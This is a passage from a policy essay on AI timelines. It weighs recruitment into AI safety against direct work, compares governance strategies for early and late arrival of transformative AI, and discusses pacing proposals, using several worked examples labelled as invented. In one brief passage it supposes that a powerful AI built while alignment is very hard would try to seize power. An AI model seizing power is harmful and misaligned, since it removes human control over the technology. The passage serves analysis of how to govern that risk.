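where *N* is the number of people, *K* is the largest number the field can hold, and *g* is the growth rate while the field is still small. One extra person today then means e^(−*gt*) × (*N*(*t*)/*N*(0))² extra people after *t* years. The table uses invented figures, with *g* at 20% and a field of 1,000 people today.

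| Years from now | Extra people, with no ceiling | Extra people, with a ceiling of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 54.6 | 0.4 |

If the field's size has a ceiling, an extra recruit today means less than half an extra person after twenty years, because the field would have been nearly full by then anyway. The recruit mainly helps the field fill sooner, which matters most if transformative AI arrives while it is still filling. Recruitment therefore does not keep becoming more valuable as the arrival date gets later. Ord argued similarly in 2014 that if an organisation soon hits a plateau, its early effort is better understood as a one-off improvement, such as raising $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000.

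Growth in AI safety seems to be limited more by the number of experienced people than by the number of applicants. MATS, a research fellowship, pairs newcomers with established researchers who supervise them for twelve weeks. In the winter of 2023–24 it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. For the summer of 2026, according to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places, with about 100 mentors. It has since moved to three cohorts a year.

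Funders have the same problem. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that as the foundation's timelines shortened, it turned to finding founders for organisations that do not yet exist, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Kairos, which runs the largest research training programme in AI safety, had three staff in January 2026.

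Faster recruitment might also bring in weaker people, which MATS can test because its mentors rate their fellows. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* shows that applications rose from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts. In the cohorts rated so far, the sixth to the ninth, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share of fellows rated at least 8 stayed between 25% and 35%. These ratings show no decline in quality, though mentors may adjust their standards to the people they get.

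Selection is also imprecise. The information MATS had from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Many rejected applicants would probably have done as well as those who got in, so a larger intake need not be much worse if there are enough mentors.

Ord also worried that rapid growth could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, is the fullest recent argument for field-building, and readers responded with a sharper version of this worry. One argued that efforts to get people to care about AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have done more harm than good. Bergal replies that the same efforts also produced the wider movement concerned with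 catastrophic risks, without which the world would be less aware of those risks. She adds that AI now attracts so much other money and interest that further recruitment can hardly speed up its development.

The effect of an individual programme is easier to estimate. In one commenter's hypothetical, 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. A programme that sent 500 people to each side would still improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Someone from MATS replied that about eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. These arguments assume that a safety researcher does at least as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm, which is the point in dispute.

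Growing the governance field also carries political risks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in the US government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* attacked it for its ties to effective altruism and for fellows who worked on policies the movement favours. Such criticism becomes more likely as a field becomes more visible in government, and recruits may lose some of the trust that makes them useful there.

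### A break-even calculation

The planner with the invented timeline now has one year of labour to put into either direct work or recruitment. Direct work is worth 1 unit in every scenario. Recruitment is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives within three years, 2 units if it arrives in three to ten years, and 5 units if it arrives later. The value stays at 5 because the field has reached its maximum size by then. These returns are also invented.

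| Arrival (all figures invented) | Planner's probability | Probability on an earlier timeline | Direct work | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 25% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| In 3 to 10 years | 35% | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| In 10 to 20 years | 20% | 10% | 1 | 5 |
| Later | 20% | 10% | 1 | 5 |

On the planner's timeline, recruitment has an expected value of 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.20 × 5 = 2.7, compared with 1 for direct work. On the earlier timeline, the chance of arrival within three years is twice as high, but recruitment is still worth more than direct work, at 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.6.

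Recruitment stops being the better choice when the planner's probability that AI arrives within three years, *p*, rises from 25% to about 72%, with the other probabilities shrinking in proportion. If AI has not arrived within three years, recruitment is worth 2.7 ÷ 0.75 = 3.6 units on average, so it breaks even when 3.6 × (1 − *p*) = 1. Some forecasters may already be above 72%. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's highest estimate for AI better than top experts before 2028 (65%), expects such AI to transform the world promptly, and adds the chance of arrival in 2028 and 2029 would probably exceed it.

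The result also depends on the returns to recruitment and direct work. If recruitment returned 40% less, it would be worth 1.6 on the planner's timeline but only 0.96 on the earlier one. If nearsightedness is as severe as Ord guessed, work done now is worth perhaps 0.1 when AI is more than ten years off, and the value of direct work falls from 1 to 0.64 on the planner's timeline. If extra effort counts for more when AI arrives early, direct work is worth more.

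The comparison also concerns a single extra year of labour. As more people recruit, mentors run short and the return on recruiting falls, so the field as a whole should do both direct work and recruiting. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, suggests in a comment Bergal published that people doing direct work should spend a larger share of their time bringing others in. This suits a field short of mentors, since the people who do the work are the ones who can teach it.

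### How soon recruits are useful

The most important factor in the calculation is that recruits contribute nothing if AI arrives before they finish training. Suppose a year of recruiting brings in *k* extra workers who start useful work *s* years from now. If AI arrives in *T* years, and *T* is greater than *s*, they will have supplied *k* × (*T* − *s*) years of work, compared with one year from someone who spent the year on direct work instead. Recruiting breaks even when *T* = *s* + 1/*k*.

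Take a recruiter who brings in half an extra worker, ready after eighteen months. The effort breaks even after three and a half years. If arrival is equally likely at any time in the next three years, it returns about 0.2 on average, so the planner's zero is nearly right. A recruiter who brings in two extra workers, ready after one year, returns about 1.3 over the same period and does better than direct work even if arrival is near. (These figures are also invented, and the mentors' time belongs in the cost.)

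Some training takes only a few months. MATS lasts twelve weeks, and within five months of one cohort's programme, 61% of its scholars were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. GovAI's fellowships last three months, and it had a record 74 fellows in 2025. GovAI also hosts scholars for a year. Its own research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, partly because it kept three former scholars.

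The Horizon Fellowship places experts in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A fellow who already knows the technology can be useful within weeks of joining a committee that is drafting a bill, so recruiting people with existing expertise produces results much sooner than general outreach to students.

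In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one participant had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved. The participant concluded that most field-building still looks very good even on very short timelines, except when it is aimed at high-school students. Governance recruits take longer to have an effect because policy work is itself slow. Someone who trains for a year and then helps to write a law that takes two years will have no effect before the third year.

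It is harder to measure how many recruits stay and how many would have come anyway. MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which 78% of respondents worked in alignment research, but only 72 people, or 46% of the alumni, answered. The true share would be 36% if all the others had left the field and 90% if they had all stayed. People who stayed are probably more willing to answer, so the real figure is likely to be below 78%. Three respondents reported working on AI capabilities.

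MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 replies, and treats the results as an upper bound for the same reason. When alumni explained how the programme had helped, 32 named better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. The last three help a person get a job, but if someone equally good would otherwise have got it, the placement figures overstate the field's gain.

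Even a perfect placement rate would not measure how many people the programme added to the field. When MATS asked its scholars from winter 2023–24 what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% mentioned it with one. Scholars could give several answers, so these groups may overlap, and at most 37% would have done such research anyway. If the planner's returns counted every recruit as a gain, removing that 37% would lower recruitment on the earlier timeline from 1.6 to 1.0, the break-even point. That correction is too severe if the programme made those scholars better researchers, as many of them believe.

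Horizon's numbers are also hard to interpret, because its programme exists to place fellows and chooses them partly for their ability to succeed in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* reports more than 80 fellows since 2022, another 35 in 2026, a placement rate of 100%, and a large majority of alumni still in policy or public service. Longterm Wiki quotes the institute's wider claim that its programmes enabled over 150 people to move into technology policy in three years. The same caution applies to the alumni destinations that GovAI names, which include the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

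In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people in the field how they got there. Bergal reports that 60% listed a programme that Coefficient Giving's team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were listed most often, by 25%, and 20% listed 80,000 Hours. Respondents were not prompted with a list, which makes the result more convincing. But everyone surveyed already worked on such risks or seemed likely to, so the survey leaves out people who attended the same events and went into other work. Coefficient Giving was also assessing its own grants.

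A better test would compare applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it. MATS has enough applicants for this, and its selection is imprecise enough that the two groups should be similar.

The present evidence suggests that training programmes bring people into the field within months, and that many of them would otherwise have come later or not at all. It cannot establish a return of 2 or 5, and Bergal does not rigorously compare field-building with direct work. She relies on experience and on colleagues' judgment that many new hires at large safety organisations would do more good by founding or helping to lead field-building organisations. Several of the people she quotes to support her view work for Coefficient Giving or receive its money. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* also argues that good field-building can enable many hours of direct work for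 each hour spent, and that qualified people tend to overlook it.

### Whether AI replaces experts or multiplies them

All these calculations assume that human labour will remain scarce until transformative AI arrives. This assumption may fail first in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the estimate on its own records, such as internal messages, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact level.

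Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 500 experts. One more adds 0.2% to its labour. If AI systems then do the work of another 9,500 people, one more expert adds only 0.01%, and a field-building programme loses most of its value. If AI instead makes each of the 500 ten times as productive, one more expert still adds 0.2%, but to a total ten times as large. Progress in AI can therefore make field-building nearly worthless or much more valuable, depending on whether AI does the experts' work or makes them more productive.

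So far, people have mostly still been needed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged its research to be significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has found human code review to be the bottleneck. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people must do the rest, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, the job can go at most ten times as fast, and any increase in human capacity speeds up the whole job.

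The human share is shrinking, though. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. In November 2025, Claude's choice was at least as good as the human researcher's in 51% of cases, and in April 2026 it was in 64%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Much of a senior researcher's contribution is choosing what to do next, so experts may not keep the multiplier for long.

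This matters most for newcomers. One commenter on Bergal's essay, who expects AI to outperform top experts in 2028, guessed that about half the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI's ability to do research. Someone who holds that view would cut back on the earliest stages of recruitment first. Another participant answered that most of the field's influence comes from helping people understand AI and the choices it creates, and that newcomers can use AI to learn faster. The first commenter accepted that the concern applies much less to policy and communications.

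An AI system can summarise a bill, compare it with foreign laws and draft amendments. In a randomised trial of legal work that GovAI describes, AI tools raised productivity by between 34% and 140% on most tasks, and current tools are better. But legislators still have to vote, regulators have to answer for their decisions, and negotiators from rival governments have to trust each other. Better analysis makes these people more productive without removing those steps, so the case for training future officials, inspectors and negotiators is stronger than the case for training more people to write policy papers.

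Slow research may also keep some value if AI takes it over. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can hand unfinished research to capable AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. A half-developed method for verifying an international agreement could also be useful in this way. Recruits' work therefore has some value even if capable AI arrives before they finish, provided that someone in authority uses it and has AI systems to continue it. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research computing to safety work, according to Mint.

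## Which governance strategies suit early and late arrival

The arrival date of transformative AI affects who will build it, and therefore whom governance work has to influence, as well as how long people have to train experts and pass laws. If it arrives in 2028, the builders will almost certainly be companies that already lead the field, but by 2045 they could be firms or state programmes that do not exist yet.

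### Whether the date changes what to do

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that most of the actions needed do not depend on when AGI arrives. He accepted that plans for AGI in one year and in a hundred years would differ, but thought the list of actions was nearly the same within a more reasonable range. He said developers should agree on what research is safe to publish, assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate with each other. He also wanted competent people to join companies and governments, and serious regulation to begin. Most of this would also help with the AI systems of 2022, so it would be useful even if the forecasts were wrong. Brundage and his colleagues had correctly expected large advances in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but the forecast had not helped them prepare much, because they still had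 to study each system once it existed.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, replied that the argument fails for very expensive measures. If a measure helps only when powerful AI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies spending twice as much for the same result. When Brundage asked for examples, Shulman named funding a preferred AI company at the leading edge, which could use up all of effective altruist donors' money, and US political spending, which could take billions a year. Brundage thought funding a company might make sense on longer timelines too, but said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample in a rewrite.

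Suppose a measure costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* only if AI arrives within a certain period, which has probability *p*. The measure is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. If the cost is 1% of the benefit, nearly everyone's probability is high enough to justify the measure, and better forecasts would not change the decision. If, hypothetically, the cost is 30% of the benefit and the period is three years, a planner who gives 25% to arrival within that period should reject the measure, and one who gives 50% should accept it. Timelines therefore matter most for measures whose ratio of cost to benefit lies between the probabilities that informed people hold. Brundage's list consists mostly of low-cost measures.

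Brundage later changed his mind, for a different reason from Shulman's. He came to think that most policymakers act only when a matter looks urgent, citing the neglected warnings about pandemics before COVID. If AI is urgent, someone has to explain credibly why. On this view, a forecast affects whether policymakers adopt good policies, even though it may not change which policies are good.

Actions that suit every arrival date may be too weak for an early one. Until 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, advocated measures that help whenever powerful AI arrives, such as outside testing of models and better security at AI companies. Clark (2025) explained in *Import AI 405* that he worried about policy bets that pay off only if powerful AI arrives soon. But he thought the measures he had advocated would almost certainly not suffice if it came in late 2026 or 2027. One bolder option was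 to dramatise a particular misuse of AI to get policymakers' attention, though they might ignore the next warning if that misuse didn't happen. In June 2026 Amodei similarly explained that the safety movement had been cautious because most policymakers saw AI as a mundane technology, so advocates mainly sought policies that kept options open or prepared for a fast reaction later.

### Campos's plans for arrival before and after 2030

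In December 2022, Siméon Campos, who later founded the AI safety organisation SaferAI, replied to Brundage that a difference of more than a couple of years in arrival time should change the plan. He used 2030 as the dividing line. The table gives his expectations and the strategies he favoured on each side of it. "Compute" means the chips and data centres that train and run AI.

| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
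|---|---|---|
| What to expect | An organisation already trying to build AGI builds it (85%). National policy has no strong positive effect (70%). A few suppliers still dominate compute (60%). The best strategies are riskier (75%). | More companies compete (90%). Compute has more suppliers (90%). China is likelier to lead than it was before 2030 (85%). Some governments join the race (80%). |
| What to favour | A security mindset inside AI companies (85%). Outreach to senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%). Wariness of large-scale coordination (80%). Company governance (75%). Not publicising AGI risk (60%). | General community building (90%). An AI safety community in China (80%). Coordination with national governments (65%). |

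The percentage beside each strategy is Campos's confidence that it matters more on one timeline than the other, not its probability of success or how much more it matters. He was 75% sure, for example, that company governance matters more if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives later. He was 90% sure that community building matters more if AGI arrives later, but he still thought it promising if AGI came sooner. The figure for China is also a comparison, and he put the chance that China would catch up by 2035 at only 35%. He set a high bar for "strong" national policy, and his example was a rule requiring labs to cut their most advanced models off from outside networks during training. He expected to revise many of the numbers.

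For an early arrival, Campos reasoned that a newcomer could hardly overtake the leading developers within seven years, because they had years of accumulated code and know-how. That left fewer than 15 candidates to build advanced AI, with OpenAI and DeepMind the most likely, and these were few enough to persuade one by one. Each researcher there who began to take the risks seriously would do more safety work and less work on raw capability. Campos guessed that persuading a senior researcher was worth at least ten times as much over the next five years as persuading a junior one, though much harder.

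He had little hope for national policy by 2030 because advocates would first have to shift public opinion, which he thought would probably take more than seven years. A short deadline also called for more tolerance of risk. If an important new organisation had good but not ideal founders, a funder who expected AGI after 2030 could wait two years for better ones, while a funder who expected it sooner should pay at once. (Critics think that such bets look good only to people who are too sure of their dates.)

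Most of these reasons weaken after 2030. Dozens of companies might be racing, which would make it hard to persuade them individually. Governments would probably have noticed how powerful AGI could be, so having people working inside them would help. Chinese developers would be more likely to lead. Campos saw little concern for safety among them and hardly any safety community in China. He advised against presenting the problem as a contest between the United States and China, since that would make alliances with Chinese researchers harder.

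One reader argued that unless takeoff lasted only weeks, governments would be important just before AGI, whatever year it arrived. Campos replied that he did not want to drop national policy, but that too many people were working on it and too few on companies, which left the field poorly prepared for AGI to arrive early. Another reader objected that companies adopt costly safety rules when a powerful state makes them a condition of doing business, and seldom because activists ask. Campos called these good points and accepted that smaller startups could also be a worry if building AGI took little more than scale.

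### Campos's expectations in December 2026

It is too early to know whether AGI will arrive before 2030, but several of Campos's expectations concern conditions before AGI, and four years have passed.

Campos's expectation about the builders has held up, although his ranking missed Anthropic, which was already developing large models in 2022 and now leads the field alongside OpenAI. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, as calling the two companies a "duopoly". That is too narrow, because Google has released four new frontier models since mid-October. Campos thought that more than 50 companies might be competing by 2030. Many firms build models, but very few are at the frontier, so a handful of people can still make agreements that matter. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026)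 reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September.

Governments became involved sooner than Campos expected. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, which is very good at hacking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says no law or fixed threshold lay behind the request, and quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account, reports that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship, and that the company said it had about 90 minutes' warning. In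 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

None of this meets Campos's standard for a strong policy, and it is doubtful that improvised orders have positive effects, so his 70% estimate has not been proved wrong. His reason for it looks weaker, because he expected attention to depend on years of advocacy, but governments have reacted mainly to what the models could do. If AI arrives early, it also becomes alarming early, and the evidence that shortens timelines also prompts governments to act. This favours Brundage's later view and the reader who expected governments to matter just before AGI.

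Legislation is harder to achieve on short timelines. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, admit that federal law looks unlikely within a few months but argue that states can move faster. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom, which California published on 18 November, recommends that the state take the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it with the legislature from January. SB 53 took a year from introduction to effect, so a law in force by the beginning of 2028 would match that pace, and one in force by next summer would be exceptionally fast. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in the paper, warns against giving up on legislation because advocates would then have to rely on persuading companies to slow down voluntarily,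 which Piper calls "a terrible plan".

China is closer to the United States in AI than Campos's division suggests. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a gap this small, Chinese developers matter to any plan for arrival before 2030. Campos left building a safety community in China for later, but anyone who wants a slowdown will soon need people in both countries who trust each other.

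Compute is still concentrated, especially in chip manufacturing. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and China is building a separate industry, but Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration gives the US government leverage over other countries. In 2022, a reader warned Campos that safety mechanisms built into chips would take years, because engineers have to develop them, governments have to require them, and new chips have to replace old ones. Campos answered that monitoring large training runs needs no new hardware, which makes it the better choice if advanced AI arrives soon.

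Campos was least sure of his advice to keep AGI risk away from the general public. He feared that explaining AGI's danger would also mean explaining its power, and that governments would then join the race. But he limited this advice to a period when governments knew little about AGI, and that period is over. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called publicly for limits on their own technology within hours of each other. By Campos's rule, talking about accidental risks is now probably a good strategy.

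His advice on companies has held up better, because they have acted while Congress has not. Anthropic has postponed training its next model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the company, though the commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that they have not given these evaluators all the access they promised. But Amodei now argues that only a legal mandate can make every company comply. Company governance therefore works best as a way to test rules that a government can later impose, and a plan for early arrival needs both company and government rules.

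### Cooperation, advantage or moratorium

Campos compared activities for a small community of advocates. In December 2024, Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke published an analysis of global AI governance strategies that compares plans for entire countries.

Under *cooperative development*, national laws and international agreements keep trustworthy developers ahead of reckless ones. The trustworthy developers use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, before dangerous abilities spread. Several developers stay in business, so no single failure is fatal. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, in law or in practice, and races to build safe and powerful AI first. It then uses its dominance to stop others from misusing the technology. Under a *global moratorium*,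 states jointly halt or greatly slow development above a certain level of ability until safety research catches up. They could do this by controlling large training runs and the sale of advanced chips.

The comparison depends on the timeline and on the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The timeline is the time until AI can fully replace a person working remotely on any economically or scientifically relevant task. This milestone is narrower than Ord's and may come earlier. Alignment difficulty is rated from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques, such as training models on human feedback, are enough. At levels 4 to 7, experimental techniques would work, such as probes that detect what a model is doing internally. At levels 8 to 10, safe AI needs a fundamentally new approach or is impossible.

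| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if arrival is extremely near | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stricter oversight, though at levels 5–6 strategic advantage can be better | Cooperative development |
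| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly under ten years | Cooperative development |

Whether it matters who builds powerful AI depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, a careful country that builds powerful AI first can protect everyone else. If alignment is nearly impossible, any country's powerful AI will try to seize power, so winning the race achieves nothing and the only useful goal is to stop the race.

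Cooperation requires a long enough timeline, because regulators need years to learn, states to reach agreements and the public to adopt defences. Martin, Bullock and Katzke also assume that a short timeline usually comes with a fast takeoff and gives attackers an edge. A single attacker can use a new technology at once, whereas a whole society has to install the defence. The timeline therefore affects their ranking of strategies in several ways, and someone who expects AI soon but thinks defences will spread quickly should give cooperation somewhat more weight than the ranking implies.

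The planner's invented timeline can show how much each input matters. It gives 35% to arrival within five years, 45% to 5 to 20 years and 20% to later. Suppose the planner also gives 30% to easy alignment, 40% to moderate and 30% to hard, independently of the date. Multiplying the probabilities for date and difficulty gives the probability of each cell in the table, and adding up the cells that favor a strategy gives the chance that it is best. For simplicity, the "easy, under 5 years" cell counts wholly as strategic advantage and the "moderate, 5 to 20 years" cell wholly as cooperative development.

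| Chance of being the best strategy (all figures invented) | Planner's view | Earlier timeline | Harder alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | 52% | 32% | 38% |
| Moratorium | 24% | 27% | 48% |
| Strategic advantage | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| Strategic advantage or moratorium, undecided | 14% | 23% | 8% |

The earlier timeline, also used above for recruitment, gives a 50% chance of arrival within three years. In the last column, the chance that alignment is hard doubles to 60%. Either change makes cooperation a worse bet. But the clear case for a moratorium depends mostly on how hard alignment is, since an earlier date alone adds only three points to that case. Someone who supports a moratorium only because AI is near is relying on the undecided cell, and therefore on a view about how safely a single national project would behave.

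These chances of being best leave out how likely each strategy is to succeed if a government attempts it. Martin, Bullock and Katzke treat all three as feasible in principle. They also assume the reader starts with no preference among them, an assumption they call unrealistic. They think cooperative development is the easiest to get governments to adopt, because it extends what governments already do, and a moratorium is the hardest. So the strategy they rank highest when time is shortest is also the slowest to arrange. A moratorium that binds only the careful developers could be worse than none, since it would use up their lead. Martin, Bullock and Katzke suggest states agree in advance on triggers, such as AI that can fully replace human researchers, so that a halt can begin as soon as there is evidence that one has been met.

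Some strategies are also harder to reverse than others. A country that begins with cooperation can later tighten its rules into a moratorium or start a national project, but one that starts a race will find it hard to win back its rivals' trust. This is a good reason to begin with cooperation when the arrival date is uncertain, though it is weaker for anyone who thinks the decision will be final within two years.

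The ranking is also partly circular because it takes the timeline as given, even though a race brings transformative AI sooner and a moratorium delays it. Martin, Bullock and Katzke recognize part of this problem, and warn that pursuing strategic advantage too early would speed up AI and worsen rivalry without winning the advantage any sooner.

### Policies that move the date

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,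 and Meta*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed building such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Methods for checking that a rival has slowed down take time to develop, so starting early would allow any later slowdown to begin sooner.

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies set common limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objected that pacing can mean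 almost anything without a timetable.

Amodei's November plan has a calendar of sorts. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
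- Outside evaluators have access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators stop models that pass set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but gives no values for the levels.

The waiting period affects the arrival date most directly. If each new model helps to build the next, a wait of *w* days delays arrival by up to *n* × *w* days, where *n* is the number of generations still needed. With four generations to go (an illustrative number), a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 8 to 12 months. Anthropic's current rule, a 14-day wait, would add less than two months. The true delay would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait, and companies could do their safety testing then instead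 of later. But if AI progress is already doubling in speed, each day of waiting would hold back more progress than it would have a few years ago.

Sacks rejected the September call by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down on their own. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, so they didn't need permission, a suspension of antitrust law or new regulators. He added that they already had commercial reasons to make their models more predictable, and that China was very unlikely to join an agreement.

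There is a good reply to part of this, which follows from the way competition sets the date. Transformative AI arrives when the first developer succeeds:

*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

where each term is one developer's date. If one developer slows down, *T* moves only as far as the next date in the list. Suppose the leader would succeed in 24 months, an American rival in 27 and a Chinese company in 33. (These are invented dates, with gaps that fit Amodei's figures.) If the leader alone delays by a year, transformative AI arrives three months later. If both American companies delay by a year, it arrives nine months later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in terms of the familiar game in which each player does better by defecting, though all would do better by cooperating. Anthropic has now done some of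 what Sacks proposed by delaying its next model. The formula shows why such a step changes the industry's date very little, though it still gives Anthropic time to make its own model safer.

The same formula supports Sacks's point about China. By Amodei's figures, American companies that slowed down together would gain 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up, less than the year or two he wants. He therefore combines the slowdown with limits on chip exports, China's remote use of data centres and the copying of American models. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further itself. If Chinese developers depend heavily on following American models, an American slowdown would slow them too and widen the last gap in the example.

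Sacks said the November plan amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that ask for them. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, whereas businesses with many small custom models could not, according to VandeHei and Allen. The objection is partly wrong because Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but it would be strong if a law defined the frontier loosely. Even a narrow law would raise costs for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would benefit Anthropic. A regulator could reduce the problem by basing the thresholds on ability and setting them independently of the companies' advice. Sacks also complained that the companies want regulation in place of liability for harm, but Amodei explicitly says that following the rules should not shield a company from being sued.

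Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi replies that this doesn't address whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. In the terms of Martin, Bullock and Katzke, Amodei wants cooperative development plus a speed limit taken from a moratorium, a combination that makes sense only if alignment is not very hard.

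All these proposals assume that policy can change the arrival date, which is usually treated as fixed. The lead-time formula takes *F*, the probability of arrival by a given year, from a forecaster, but if policy can delay arrival, *F* depends partly on the planner's choices. If pacing delayed every possible arrival on the planner's timeline by one year, a three-year project would keep 83% of its value instead of 75%, and a ten-year project 45% instead of 40%. Every slow project in the field would gain, including those unrelated to pacing. But a year's delay would also postpone the medical and economic benefits that Amodei describes.

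Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. The arrival date also depends on what people do, which complicates the use of forecasts. If a warning that AI is two years away persuades governments to slow it down, the warning will look wrong even though it was right about what would have happened otherwise.

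Pacing takes time to put in place, even though it is meant to give governance more time. A law that takes two years to pass and come into force has no effect on arrivals before then, which have a 17% chance on the planner's timeline. Hashim and colleagues quote Christiano as giving roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within one year on the current path. For someone who agrees, a slowdown that companies can begin within weeks is more valuable than a stronger one that Congress might pass in 2028. Even a delay of only a few months might give a state or federal law the time it needs to come into force.

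## In which scenarios extra effort changes most

Plans for early arrival and plans for late arrival compete for the same people and money. Knowing how likely each scenario is does not settle the competition, because a year of work may change a great deal in one scenario and almost nothing in another. The expected value of a piece of work is

Σ *P(s)* × *L(s)*

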